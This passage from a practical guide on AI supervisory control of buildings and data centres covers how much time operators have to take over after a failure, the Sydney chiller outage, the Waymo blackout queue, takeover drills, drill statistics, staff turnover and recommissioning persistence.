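These values are illustrative. A change of 1 K (kelvin) equals a change of 1 °C, and 1 MW is 1 MJ per second. The formula treats the heat flow as constant, which suits servers. An office loses heat more slowly as it cools, so if it starts 20 °C warmer than the outdoors, it has about 5.9 hours. The weather matters much more, since on a colder night, with a loss of 300 kW, the formula gives only 3.7 hours.

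The formula also assumes that everything in the hall warms up together. If the hall holds 1,000 cubic metres of air and the air absorbed all the heat, it would warm by 10 °C in about 12 seconds. The racks, walls and water pipes absorb most of the heat, but slowly, so the air reaching the servers can get too hot well before 500 seconds have passed. A short test is therefore more reliable than a calculation. In an office, an engineer can turn the heating off for an hour on a mild night and record how quickly the rooms cool.

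Losing the AI is usually much less serious than losing the cooling. If the AI's server fails, the chillers keep running at the last setpoint. If the hall then gains 50 kW more heat than the chillers remove, it will take 2.8 hours to warm by 10 °C. The 8 minutes apply only if all the cooling stops, for example because the AI wrongly switches off every chiller. An owner should calculate how long the same warming would take after the worst command that the operating limits allow, and tighten the limits if nobody could respond in that time.

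### The time people need

The next table gives illustrative times for a technician who is already at the data centre and for one who is asleep at home when the office heating fails.

| Stage | Data hall | Office |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm sounds and the technician answers it | 1 min | 45 min |
| The technician works out what is wrong | 5 min | 20 min |
| The technician reaches the controls | 4 min | 45 min |
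| The technician changes the settings | 5 min | 10 min |
| The equipment starts to have an effect | 5 min | 30 min |
| **Total** | **20 min** | **2.5 hours** |
| **Time available** | **8 min** | **5.6 hours** |

A technician who is woken at home and has to drive in still has three hours to spare, but the one in the data centre is 12 minutes too late. Local automation therefore has to restore some cooling in the data hall first, so that the plant is no longer heating up when the technician takes over. The alarm also has to be timed carefully, because a watchdog with a 15-minute limit would not alert anyone until after the hall's 8 minutes had run out.

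People can easily underestimate how long it takes to understand a fault. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes operators of manually controlled plants who came to work 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act sooner than that has very little information to work with.

Bainbridge suggests manual shutdown only where the process can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If a failure causes damage within seconds, an automatic system has to respond. If nobody can make that response reliable and the damage would be unacceptable, she says, the plant should not exist. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of power grids, where balancing supply and demand within milliseconds is too fast for any person.

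For the office, remote access could save the 45-minute drive. But it may fail together with the AI if both use the same internet connection, so the owner should plan for the drive.

### When the chillers would not restart

Microsoft's staff ran out of time at a data centre in the Sydney area on 30 August 2023. A dip in the supply voltage stopped the five chillers cooling two data halls, and only one of the two standby chillers started. None of the reports mentions AI, but a building operator could face the same task after any failure of automatic control.

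Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023) gives the timeline. The voltage dipped at 08:41 UTC, early evening in Sydney, and by 08:43 the five chillers had failed to restart. Staff reached them on the roof an hour after the dip, according to The Register's *Microsoft admits slim staff and broken automation contributed to Azure outage* (2023). By 11:15 several restarts had failed, and at 11:34 Microsoft decided to shut down the equipment in both halls.

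Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft says insufficient staff numbers contributed to Azure outage in Sydney* explains that nobody could restart the five chillers by hand once the chilled water had passed a certain temperature. Staff therefore had less time to act than the servers alone would have allowed. An owner should ask equipment makers about any such threshold and calculate how long the plant would take to reach it. If the water becomes too warm for a restart after 20 minutes, a technician who arrives after 30 can't restart the chillers by hand, even if the servers are still cool.

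Microsoft concluded that its night team of three was too small to restart the chillers in time on such a large site. It temporarily raised the number to seven, Data Center Dynamics reported. The extra technicians were to stay ready for manual restarts until Microsoft changed the chiller management system, according to a later Data Center Dynamics article on staffing.

Turning off servers helps because it reduces $Q$. If only one of five chillers were working in the illustrative 1 MW hall, the net heat would be 0.8 MW and staff would have about 10 minutes to respond. Turning off half the servers would reduce the net heat to 0.3 MW and extend the time to 28 minutes. Turning off four-fifths of them would stop the hall from warming. An emergency plan for a data hall should therefore list which servers to turn off first and who may give the order without waiting for a manager.

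In Sydney, staff followed the written procedure, but it did not bring the chillers back. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* suggests that the procedure did not allow for a failure of that size. In November 2025, staff and contractors at a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, did not follow the standard procedure for draining cooling towers before freezing weather, and the cooling system became overloaded. Markets run by the exchange company CME Group stopped for more than 10 hours, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). A drill should therefore check both that staff can follow the procedure and that the procedure works.

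### Harder work with less practice

Bainbridge argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which tend to be the difficult ones. The operator is also supposed to take over when the automation fails. Something is usually wrong with the plant at that moment, so the operator needs more skill and less other work than usual, but has had little practice because the automation has been running the plant.

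She writes that an experienced operator controlling a process by hand moves it smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Manual skills fade without use, especially the judgement of how much to change and when, so an expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner. The expert may then be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction.

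Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it. Bainbridge argues that people learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They forget what they're taught in a classroom if they don't also do practical exercises.

Only part of this applies to a supervisory AI that chooses setpoints. The PID loops still move the valves, so the operator doesn't need to be skilled at controlling them by hand. But the operator no longer practises choosing setpoints, and may forget the knowledge behind those choices. For example, the operator may forget that the north wing needs heat from 4 a.m. after a cold weekend, or that starting two chillers together trips a breaker. If the AI has replaced the PID loops too, Bainbridge's warning about manual control applies in full.

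Watching a screen does not preserve these skills. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can write numbers without noticing what they are. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a research review, also lists the loss of manual skill and a weaker sense of control among the effects of supervising automation.

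Automation can also hide a growing fault until little capacity is left to correct it. Suppose a cooling coil slowly clogs with dirt. The AI compensates with colder water and faster fans, so the rooms stay comfortable. Once the chiller reaches full output, the AI can't add more cooling, and neither can an operator who takes over. An alarm on spare capacity, as well as on room temperature, would give the operator more time.

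Bainbridge recommends that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If that is impractical, she recommends a simulator, which can be very simple if it only has to teach basic behaviour. She adds that the most successful automation, which people rarely need to correct, may require the most spending on training. An owner who bought an AI partly to reduce labour may not welcome this advice.

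Her paper is a short argument that draws on earlier studies, with examples from process plants and aircraft. It gives no figure for how quickly a building operator forgets, but it explains why years without an incident are poor evidence that the staff could handle one.

### Experiments on taking back control

In *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition*, seven graduate students in Shanghai operated a simulated process plant. Each had trained for more than 10 hours, and the researchers chose only people whose performance had become consistently satisfactory. During each session, parts of the automation failed on a fixed schedule. Until the automation recovered, the participant controlled those parts manually, using a mouse to bring any stray reading back into its target range.

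The experiment mainly concerned the participants' mental workload, but its set-up is still a useful reference because they had recent practice and were at the controls when the failure came. A technician who has just woken up and last ran the plant manually two years ago has neither advantage. The participants' ten hours of practice is also more than many building operators are likely to get with a fallback unless someone schedules it.

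In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), participants did a simulated air-traffic control task with software that helped them find aircraft on conflicting paths. One version of the software automated more of the task than the other. When the software failed to resolve a conflict, participants had to resolve it themselves. Those with the less automated version resolved these conflicts faster.

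This is probably because they had stayed more involved in the task. If this carries over to buildings, an operator who approves the AI's plan each morning should take over faster than one who only receives alarms. But air-traffic conflicts develop quickly, and a slower response may not matter in an office where the operator has five hours to spare. The experiment also measured how fast people responded to a missed conflict, not how much skill they lose over the years.

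People may also not take over at all. In *Under pressure*, a driving-simulator study with at least 32 participants, six drivers resumed control after a failure without a warning, and nine did after a failure that the car's screen made obvious. This difference was not statistically significant. The car kept driving in both cases, so many drivers may have seen no need to act. A building operator could also see no need to act when the AI fails but the rooms still feel fine, so the alarm should state what the operator has to do and by when.

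### When every site calls at once

A company that looks after many buildings may have a few operators in one control room. Suppose four operators cover 100 sites, each site needs help once a month, and each case takes 12 minutes. They handle about three cases a day, or 40 minutes of work, so the staffing looks generous. Then the AI supplier's cloud fails and all 100 sites hand back control together. If every site needs a person, the last one waits

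$$W = \frac{n\,s}{m} = \frac{100 \times 12}{4} = 300\ \text{minutes}$$

where $n$ is the number of sites, $s$ the time per site and $m$ the number of operators. The office with 5.6 hours could wait 5 hours, but only if the technician then needed less than 36 minutes to fix it.

A smaller surge can cause the same trouble more slowly. The four operators can handle 20 sites an hour. If 30 an hour need help, the queue grows by 10 each hour. After three hours the queue has 30 sites, and a new request waits an hour and a half for an operator.

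When a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many of Waymo's robotaxis needed help from a small group of remote workers at once. The driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars depended on these workers even though the workers only give advice and don't take over the driving.

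In a filing to the state's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. In the first hours, they had no notable problems with the dark traffic lights. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

The filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo adds that ordinary traffic and other causes explain some of the stops. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this appears to confuse stops with cars, as the 829 cars averaged almost two such stops each. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, which matches the remaining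 4 per cent of stops.

Emergency dispatchers trying to clear the streets also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold at least once. According to the transportation authority, Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

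Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's own account partly supports this. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so requests at even a small share of them could create a long queue.

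Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. This average is a poor guide to whether staff could handle a surge of requests in one city. A better measure is how many requests the staff can answer in an hour compared with how many could arrive. Outsiders can't calculate this because none of seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often their remote staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

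Waymo has since added an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark an area as having no power so that cars there send fewer requests. Both changes deal with one common cause, power outages. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company paused its service there again on 18 November 2026 after cars got stuck on flooded streets.

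For buildings, the best protection is a local fallback that takes over without waiting for a person. If it works at 95 of the 100 sites, the operators have only five left to handle, and the last site waits 15 minutes instead of five hours. Central software should also combine the 100 alarms into one incident and sort the sites by how much time each has left, so a server room comes before an office. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a continuous stream of alerts can overwhelm operators just when decisions are urgent.

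Some simultaneous failures are avoidable. A supplier can send an update to five buildings first and wait a few days before sending it to the rest. When the AI service is restored, the sites should switch back in small groups, because a fault in it would otherwise affect all of them again.

### Planning a drill

A takeover drill creates a controlled failure and measures how people and equipment respond. Someone who does not take part in the response should lead the drill and have authority to stop it at any time. Before starting, the leader checks the weather, the fallback, the stored default values, and whether anything else uses a connection that will be cut. Unplugging the internet link, for example, might also disconnect a lift telephone or the fire alarm line.

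| Failure | How to create it | What the staff have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The AI stops | Suspend the AI's account in the BMS | Confirm that the fallback controls every setpoint |
| The AI makes a poor choice | Send a harmless setpoint, 1 °C from the right one, from the AI's account | Notice it and override it |
| A sensor fails | Freeze one reading that goes to the AI, but leave the fallback's copy alone | Find the false reading with another instrument |
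| The network fails | Disconnect the building from the internet | Use the local screen and a printed plan |
| The failure happens at night | Repeat any of these at 2 a.m. with the usual night staff | Answer the call, get into the building and find the controls |

Announced drills are the right way to start, because people can ask questions and engineers can watch the equipment closely. But people know the time and the failure in advance, so an announced drill cannot test whether anyone would have noticed the failure. The owner can next give only a range of dates, and later run a drill without telling the person on duty. The drill leader, the security desk and anyone whose safety depends on the system should still know about it. In a hospital, that includes ward staff, and it is safer to begin in an empty ward.

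Unannounced drills can damage trust in the AI. Bainbridge advises against frequently making a computer fail on purpose to keep operators alert, because they will stop trusting it. The drill leader should tell the staff immediately afterwards that the failure was deliberate. The log should also record this, so that nobody later counts the failure as a real fault.

The drill leader needs firm limits for when to stop the drill. In an office, these might be a room below 19 °C, a chiller fault or a real alarm anywhere in the building. Staff need an agreed phrase that means "this is real", or they may treat a genuine fire alarm as part of the exercise. Stopping the drill has to return the plant to a known safe state in one step. This normally means running the fallback, since the AI may be the part under test.

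The owner should set the pass criteria before the drill. For the office in the earlier tables, they might be these:

- Someone acknowledges the alarm within 15 minutes.
- Within an hour of arriving, that person can state what is controlling each main setpoint.
- The whole takeover takes less than half of the time available.

The limit is half of 5.6 hours, or 2.8 hours, so the technician who took 2.5 hours would pass. On the colder night with a 300 kW heat loss, the office has only 3.7 hours and the limit drops to about 1.9 hours, so the same technician would fail. A drill in mild weather can therefore mislead if it only tests whether the rooms stay warm. The owner should time how long people take to take over and compare that with the time available on the coldest night the building is likely to face.

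Requiring staff to follow every line of the procedure would be a mistake. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that training and procedures often treat variation in how people work as a liability, although the procedures would rarely work without it. The Sydney staff needed a solution that was not in their instructions. If an operator in a drill departs from the plan and restores safe control faster, the owner should pass the operator and consider changing the plan. But some steps must stay compulsory, such as locking off the power before reaching into a fan.

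The drill ends once control has returned to the AI, with the same checks as after a real handback. The leader must also remove whatever created the failure, because a sensor reading left frozen after the drill becomes a real fault. If the AI learns from results, the supplier should exclude the drill's data from training.

### How other fields practise

Medical research gives a rough idea of how long skills last after practice. *Cohort study of neonatal resuscitation skill retention in frontline healthcare facilities* followed simulation training at 64 health centres in Bihar, India, where staff practised reviving newborn babies. Between the middle and the end of the first training, the number of centres that ventilated the baby effectively rose by 31.1 per cent, and the number that checked its heart rate rose by 13.1 per cent. By the time repeat training began, at least a year after the first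 phase had ended, effective ventilation had declined by 26.2 per cent and heart rate checks by 20.9 per cent.

Much of the gain had therefore disappeared. But the study assessed centres rather than individuals, and some trained staff may have left, so the decline does not show how much each person forgot. Resuscitation is also a manual skill performed under extreme time pressure, while an office operator has time to read a checklist. An annual drill may be enough for an office operator with a checklist, but probably not for staff in a data hall.

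Sullivan, Elshenawy and colleagues (2019), in *Acquiring and Maintaining Technical Skills Using Simulation*, found little agreement in medicine about when to repeat training. They distinguish initial, maintenance, booster and refresher training by the learner's remaining competence and the frequency and intensity of training. A building owner can apply these distinctions to operators. An operator who ran the fallback last month may need only a 20-minute exercise, while one who has not used it for two years should start again with a supervised session.

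*Simulation as a Training Method for Electricity Workers' Safety* stresses the discussion after a simulation. Simulations let people stop and think about what was safe and what was reckless, which is harder in ordinary work, when they are trying to get the job done. After a building drill, the operator should explain what each screen seemed to show at the time, since a misleading display may have caused a slow response.

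Nurses and grid operators can't create a real emergency for practice, but building operators can hand control of an office to its fallback on a day with mild weather, and the worst likely result is a slightly higher energy bill. Owners who already run the fallback every eighth day to measure savings can have a different operator make the switch each time. This costs almost nothing extra and comes close to Bainbridge's advice that operators regularly take hands-on control.

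Simulation is still better for failures that are too dangerous to create, such as a boiler breaking down during a hard frost. A trainer can run a simple simulation by showing the operator recorded readings from a bad day, a few minutes at a time, and asking what to do next. Because nobody can rehearse a fault that nobody has imagined, Bainbridge wants training for extreme situations to teach general problem-solving strategies rather than responses to particular faults.

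### Days or weeks without the AI

A drill usually covers the first few hours, but a real loss of automation can last much longer. The aluminium producer Norsk Hydro, for example, had to run plants manually for a long time after a cyberattack in 2019. A building could lose its AI for weeks if an attack disabled the supplier or if engineers needed that long to find the cause of a dangerous command.

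Prolonged manual operation requires many people. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at the controls around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. San Francisco had a similar problem on the night of the power cut, when each junction with dark signals needed its own police officers to direct traffic, leaving them unavailable for other work.

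A good fallback avoids most of this effort because conventional software chooses the setpoints and people only check the results. The owner should still find out what the AI did that the fallback does not. For example, the AI may have started the heating early on Mondays or moved ventilation to the hours before a storm. Someone then has to remember to do these jobs or program them into the BMS.

Running a building on its fallback for a full week once a year would reveal more than several short drills. Some problems may not appear until the third day, when the weekend schedule begins or the only person who understands the boiler goes home. The week should fall in the heating or cooling season, but the owner can avoid the most extreme weather.

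Operators may also choose manual control for their own reasons. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She links this to how much skill matters to people's work and status. If the log shows unplanned takeovers, the owner should ask the operators why they took over before forbidding it, because they may have been practising or may have noticed a fault.

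### What twelve passes prove

Suppose a building passes a drill every month for a year. If each takeover has the same chance $p$ of failing and the drills are independent, the chance of 12 passes in a row is $(1-p)^{12}$. The highest failure rate that still fits this record at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which that chance is 5 per cent:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.22$$

Passing all 12 monthly drills in a year does not rule out a failure rate as high as about 22 per cent. One failure among the 12 raises that upper limit to about 34 per cent. Lowering the limit to 5 per cent would take 59 passes in a row, or almost five years of monthly drills. A team that fails one takeover in ten would still pass all 12 drills 28 per cent of the time.

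The number of independent drills is often smaller than the number held. If the same experienced engineer handles all 12, the drills show little about her four colleagues. Twelve repetitions of one failure in a single afternoon are even weaker evidence, because everyone remembers the previous attempt. A year's drills may also leave some conditions largely untested. If ten took place by day and two at night, the failure rate at night could be as high as 78 per cent.

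The result covers only the conditions in the drills. Passing with the internet connected does not show that staff could manage without it, and a drill at one site does not show what happens when 100 sites need help. The owner can instead spread the 12 drills over different people, hours and failures. The 22 per cent limit then applies to that mixture, and the drills give very little evidence about any single combination. Varying the drills is usually still better, because most drills are meant to find weaknesses and repeating an easy one finds few.

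The owner learns more from recorded takeover times than from pass-or-fail results. Twelve takeovers of 60 to 100 minutes would all pass the 2.8-hour (168-minute) limit with a comfortable margin. Twelve takeovers of 160 to 165 minutes would also pass, but one locked door would make the next one fail. If the times get longer from one season to the next, the owner can arrange more practice before anyone fails.

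Drill records could also help fill a wider gap in the evidence on AI agents. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that look up information and diagnose faults, but much less for those that change the system themselves. They want evaluations to measure recovery and human intervention as well as diagnostic quality. A building owner can start by recording who was on duty during each drill and a time for each of the five stages in the takeover table.

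## What happens when trained staff leave?

An owner can't rely on last year's drill results once the people who took part have left. Suppose an office has one trained night operator, and she has a 20 per cent chance of leaving in any year. The chance that she is still there after three years is

$$0.8^3 = 0.512$$

or about 51 per cent. The office therefore has a 49 per cent chance of losing the only person who knows how to run it at night without the AI.

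### How often do people leave?

The 20 per cent is an assumption, but US employment figures give a rough lower limit. Stationary engineers and boiler operators run heating and other plant in large buildings and factories. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives their number as 33,300 in 2024 and projects 34,000 in 2034, with 3,800 job openings a year. Growth accounts for about 70 of those openings. The other 3,730 replace people who leave the occupation, about 11 per cent of the workforce each year.

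The Bureau of Labor Statistics projections do not count people who change employers but stay in the same occupation. If an office's only trained operator takes the same job at a hospital, the office has nobody trained, but the 11 per cent does not include that departure. Turnover at a single site is therefore probably higher than 11 per cent.

| Chance of leaving each year | One trained operator leaves within three years | Two trained operators both leave within three years |
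|---|---|---|
| 11% | 30% | 9% |
| 20% | 49% | 24% |
| 30% | 66% | 43% |

The last column assumes that nobody trains a replacement and that the two people leave independently of each other. But an owner who changes maintenance contractors could lose both on the same day.

Retirement is easier to plan for, because people usually give months of notice. About 39 per cent of US facilities managers are over 55, compared with 28 per cent of all workers, according to figures from the property company JLL reported by Fortune (2026). Finding a successor in time may be harder. TWinFM's *Over Half Of Facilities Management Teams Have Reported Understaffing* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 200 building professionals in which 51 per cent of organisations were short of staff. If the job stays empty for two months, the old operator never meets the new one.

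Departures at the integrator and the supplier matter as well as those among the building's own staff. If the AI depends on one operator, one engineer at the integrator and one at the supplier, and each has a 20 per cent chance of leaving per year, the chance that all three are still in place after three years is 13 per cent.

### What they take with them

The table gives illustrative examples of what the night operator might know and never have written down.

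| Knowledge | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Why a limit exists | The chilled water must stay below 8.5 °C because a paper archive on the third floor needs dry air | Someone raises the limit to save energy, and the paper goes mouldy |
| Which sensors mislead | A corridor sensor reads 2 °C too high when the sun reaches it | The new operator overrides the AI to cool a corridor that isn't hot |
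| Which overrides are temporary | A fan runs at full speed until a new damper motor arrives | The fan runs at full speed for two years |
| How the fallback behaves | On Mondays it starts the heating two hours later than the AI does | The new operator thinks the fallback has failed and switches the AI back on |
| Whom to call | One engineer at the integrator set up the watchdog | The new operator spends an hour on a general helpline |

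The integrator's engineer may be the only person who knows which setpoints lack a priority array or which controller runs the watchdog. Someone at the supplier may remember why the training data leaves out last March. In the Trane trials, the facility managers needed 59 limits on the AI, and a later engineer would not know why unless someone had written down the reason for each.

Buildings with ordinary controls have had this problem for decades. In *Persistence of Benefits from New Building Commissioning*, Friedman, Potter and colleagues studied ten US buildings two to eight years after commissioning, the process of checking that a new building's systems work as intended. Operators who took part in commissioning learned how their systems worked, but often took that knowledge with them when they left. A new operator typically got about one day's walk-through with the old one, which is too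 short to show how the systems run at night, on weekends and in freezing weather. Seven of the ten buildings did not have their commissioning report on site. The researchers excluded six other buildings because those had no commissioning documents at all, so ordinary buildings may be worse off than these ten.

### Do carefully chosen settings last?

In recommissioning, engineers retune a building's existing controls to save energy, then leave. Several studies have measured how much of the saving remained years later, though they concern building controls in general, not AI.

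*Review on Persistence of Commissioning Benefits in New and Existing Buildings* (Toole and Claridge, 2006) summarises results from Texas, California, Oregon and Colorado. *An Evaluation of Savings and Measure Persistence from Retrocommissioning* (Bourassa, Piette and Motegi) gives more detail on the Californian results, which come from eight buildings in Sacramento. *How Retrocommissioning Leads to Long-Term Energy Efficiency* (Gunasingh, Lord and Hackel) reports a larger field study of 28 buildings in Illinois. *Long-term savings persistence from existing building commissioning and retrofits* (Ssembatya, Fu and Claridge, 2021) uses the longest set of records, from 1997 to 2018, to model what savings would remain after ten years without follow-up.

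| Buildings | Time after retuning | What remained | Main causes of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on a Texas campus | 3 to 4 years | Savings fell from 39% to 32% of energy costs in two years | Equipment and control faults in two buildings; changed settings |
| 8 in Sacramento | Up to 4 years | Electricity savings fell from about 10.5% in year two to 8% in year four | Unclear, because an energy crisis in 2001 temporarily increased savings |
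| 3 in Oregon | 4 years | 89% of the electricity savings, none of the gas savings | Probably ageing air-powered controls |
| 1 in Colorado | 7 years | 83% of the electricity savings, all of the gas savings | Little loss |
| 28 in Illinois | 3 to 6 years | 61% of the electricity savings | Staff turnover, lack of training, refits |
| 9 on a central plant | 10 years (modelled) | 59% of savings in heating water, 81% in chilled water, 88% in electricity | Not separated |

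Most of the savings lasted for several years, but the results varied widely. In Illinois, buildings that engineers retuned in 2010 and 2011 kept 76 per cent of their electricity savings, while those retuned in 2013 and 2014 kept only 49 per cent. The newer group did worse because two very large sites lost most of their savings.

The studies also disagree about the cause. Millette and Salazar (2023), in *Connecticut RCx Persistence Study*, a review draft for the state's energy-efficiency board, conclude that human factors such as turnover and lack of training cause most failures. They base this on interviews with nine contractors and vendors and on earlier studies of the same kind of work, including Friedman and colleagues' study, so it is not fully independent evidence. In Texas, researchers who measured energy use found that two buildings with faulty equipment and controls accounted for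 three-quarters of the lost savings, and that repairs restored those savings.

These explanations overlap more than they seem to. A stuck valve is a mechanical fault, but someone who knows the building is more likely to notice it. Interviews may count how many settings failed, while a meter measures the energy lost. One broken valve can waste more energy than ten badly chosen schedules.

Training seems to help savings last. People at four of the Sacramento sites named it as the main non-energy benefit of recommissioning, and all four sites kept good savings. People at a fifth site saw no value in the training, and by the fourth year that site was using 2 per cent more electricity than before recommissioning. In Illinois, savings also lasted better where staff had received training. Neither study assigned training at random, so managers of well-run buildings may have both trained more people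 and maintained their equipment better.

The Colorado building is a counter-example, because it kept most of its savings after its entire operating staff changed. It shows that settings can stay in place after the people who understood them leave, although one building isn't enough to establish that turnover is harmless.

Some settings last because operators can't easily change them. Friedman and colleagues found that repairs to wiring and changes deep in the control program usually lasted, but four of six occupancy schedules, which anyone could edit, did not. In Illinois, savings lasted better where an outside contractor managed the building management system, because in-house staff often overwrote the new settings while dealing with complaints.

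An owner who puts the AI's operating limits in the supplier's software, out of the staff's reach, risks keeping limits that no longer serve a purpose. If the archive moves out of the office, for example, the 8.5 °C limit could waste energy for years because nobody left in the building knows why it is there. Each limit should be stored with the reason for it and the name of someone who can approve a change.

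### Does AI preserve knowledge or hide its loss?

In Commercial Observer's *How to Turn Facilities Managers Into Advocates for Autonomous Buildings*, the Siemens executive Delphine Clément argues that teams in autonomous buildings do not depend on individual members, because all the information they need is in one place. Siemens sells building technology and she offers no data, but the claim is plausible for some kinds of knowledge. For example, an AI can learn from temperature records that the north wing needs heat from 4 a.m. after a cold weekend, and keep using that pattern after the operator who first noticed it retires.

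The AI can't learn every reason from past records. If the 8.5 °C limit has always kept the archive from becoming damp, the records include no damp days, so the AI can't work out from them what the limit protects. A person has to write that down, and an ordinary document would do. *Buildings Are for Humans*, a trade essay from May 2026, gives the example of a 78 °F (about 26 °C) sensor reading that sets off the same alert in an operating theatre and a meeting room, though it is a safety problem only in the theatre. The essay argues that AI lacks this background unless people supply it in a structured form.

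The opposite view follows from Bainbridge's argument about lost practice. While the AI works, new operators never have to choose the setpoints themselves, so nobody finds out that they can't. The recommissioning studies don't settle the matter, because they measured energy use while the controls were working. The new staff in Colorado kept most of the savings, but nobody tested whether they could have run the building after a control failure.

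Both views can be right about the same building, which may run well with the AI on and badly with it off. To distinguish them, researchers would have to switch off the automation and time how long operators need to take over, before and after experienced operators leave. They would also need similar buildings without AI for comparison, because new operators are probably slower everywhere. Operators in both groups of buildings should do the same task, such as choosing safe setpoints by hand. The times below are illustrative.

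| | Experienced operators | Their replacements | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings with AI | 60 min | 150 min | 90 min |
| Buildings without AI | 50 min | 90 min | 40 min |

In this example, turnover adds 50 minutes more in the buildings with AI, which would support the view that AI hides lost skill. If turnover added only 10 minutes there and 40 elsewhere, that would support Clément's view. Energy use and complaints during normal operation would not distinguish the two views, because under both, the building should run well while the AI is on.

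Owners who buy AI may already be short of experienced staff, which would distort a comparison between buildings with and without it. An owner with 40 similar buildings could avoid this by choosing 20 at random to get the AI first. With one night operator per building and annual turnover of 20 per cent, about ten buildings in each group would lose their original operator within three years. That might be enough to detect a difference of 50 minutes, but probably not a difference of 10 minutes.

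### A handover that someone can check

An owner can act without waiting for that research. Each part of the handover should end in a test, because a signed form that says "handover complete" shows very little.

| Part of the handover | Test |
|---|---|
| Current control description | The new operator uses it to predict what the fallback will do, then switches to the fallback and compares |
| Register of overrides | Every override in the BMS matches an entry with a reason, a responsible person and an expiry date |
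| Named deputies | The deputy answers a call at night and can reach the controls |
| Supervised practice | The new operator carries out a handback and later returns control to the AI while the old operator watches |
| Account rights | The new operator's login can send and release an override, and the old operator's login stops working after the last day |
| Takeover before departure | The new operator runs a full shift on the fallback without help |

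The systems manual that Friedman and colleagues recommend is a good start for the control description. It covers what the designers intended, how the systems work, the order in which equipment operates, and the problems engineers found during commissioning. For a building with AI, the owner should add the operating limits and the reasons for them, the fallback's settings, known sensor faults, and the names of people to call. Millette and Salazar also suggest recording training sessions on video and having the BMS show an error message when someone alters a setpoint. That message could show the next operator the reason for the setting.

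During the final takeover, the old operator should stay silent unless safety is at risk. Whenever the new operator can't answer a question from the description, the old operator can add the missing information before leaving. Many US employers already require boiler operators to pass a licence or company exam before they work unsupervised, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. An owner could likewise require new operators to complete this shift before they work alone at night.

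Before closing a departing operator's login, the owner should move programs that run under it, such as the watchdog, to an account that belongs to no individual, and test them there. If the IT department deletes that login while the watchdog still depends on it, the watchdog stops too, and nobody may notice until the AI's server fails and its old commands stay in force. Former staff at the integrator and supplier may also still have remote access, so the owner should ask both companies for a current list of users.

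Some people leave without notice, which makes a joint shift impossible. A trained deputy is the main protection, as long as the owner replaces whoever leaves. If training a replacement takes three months and turnover is 20 per cent a year, there is about a 5 per cent chance that the deputy also leaves during that gap. Without a deputy, the building will have no trained night operator for those three months. The deputy should run the handover tests once a year even if nobody plans to leave.

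The supplier and the integrator need deputies too. An owner can check the supplier's deputy by asking them to restore last month's version of the model on a test computer, using only the written instructions, while the usual engineer is on holiday.

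## What happens when the owner and the supplier disagree?

If the people who negotiated an AI contract have left, their successors can rely only on the contract and the records to settle a dispute. The table lists the likely disputes.

| Dispute | What the owner may claim | What the supplier may answer | Useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed savings | The building saved less energy than the supplier guaranteed | The weather, the tenants or the operators caused it | Meter readings, the baseline, a list of changes to the building |
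| Discomfort | The AI let the rooms overheat | The rooms stayed within the agreed range | Room temperatures from a sensor the AI doesn't use |
| Equipment damage | The AI started a chiller too often | The chiller was already worn | Starts per hour before and after the AI arrived, maintenance records |
| Unapproved update | A new version caused a fault | The contract allowed routine updates | Version history, approvals |
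| Access to data | The data comes from the owner's building | Some of it would reveal trade secrets | The contract's list of data and file formats |
| Override | The operator had to step in | The override prevented the savings | The setpoint in use, who set it and why |

One fault can lead to several of these disputes. Suppose the supplier installs an update without approval, the rooms get too hot, and the operator overrides the AI for a month. The savings disappear, and the owner blames the update while the supplier blames the override. They can at least use the log to establish the order of events, which matters because an override that began before the update can't have been a response to it.

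A damaged chiller can cost far more than a year's savings. A supplier may limit its liability to, say, one year's fees, so the owner should compare that limit with the price of the equipment before signing.

### Calculating the saving

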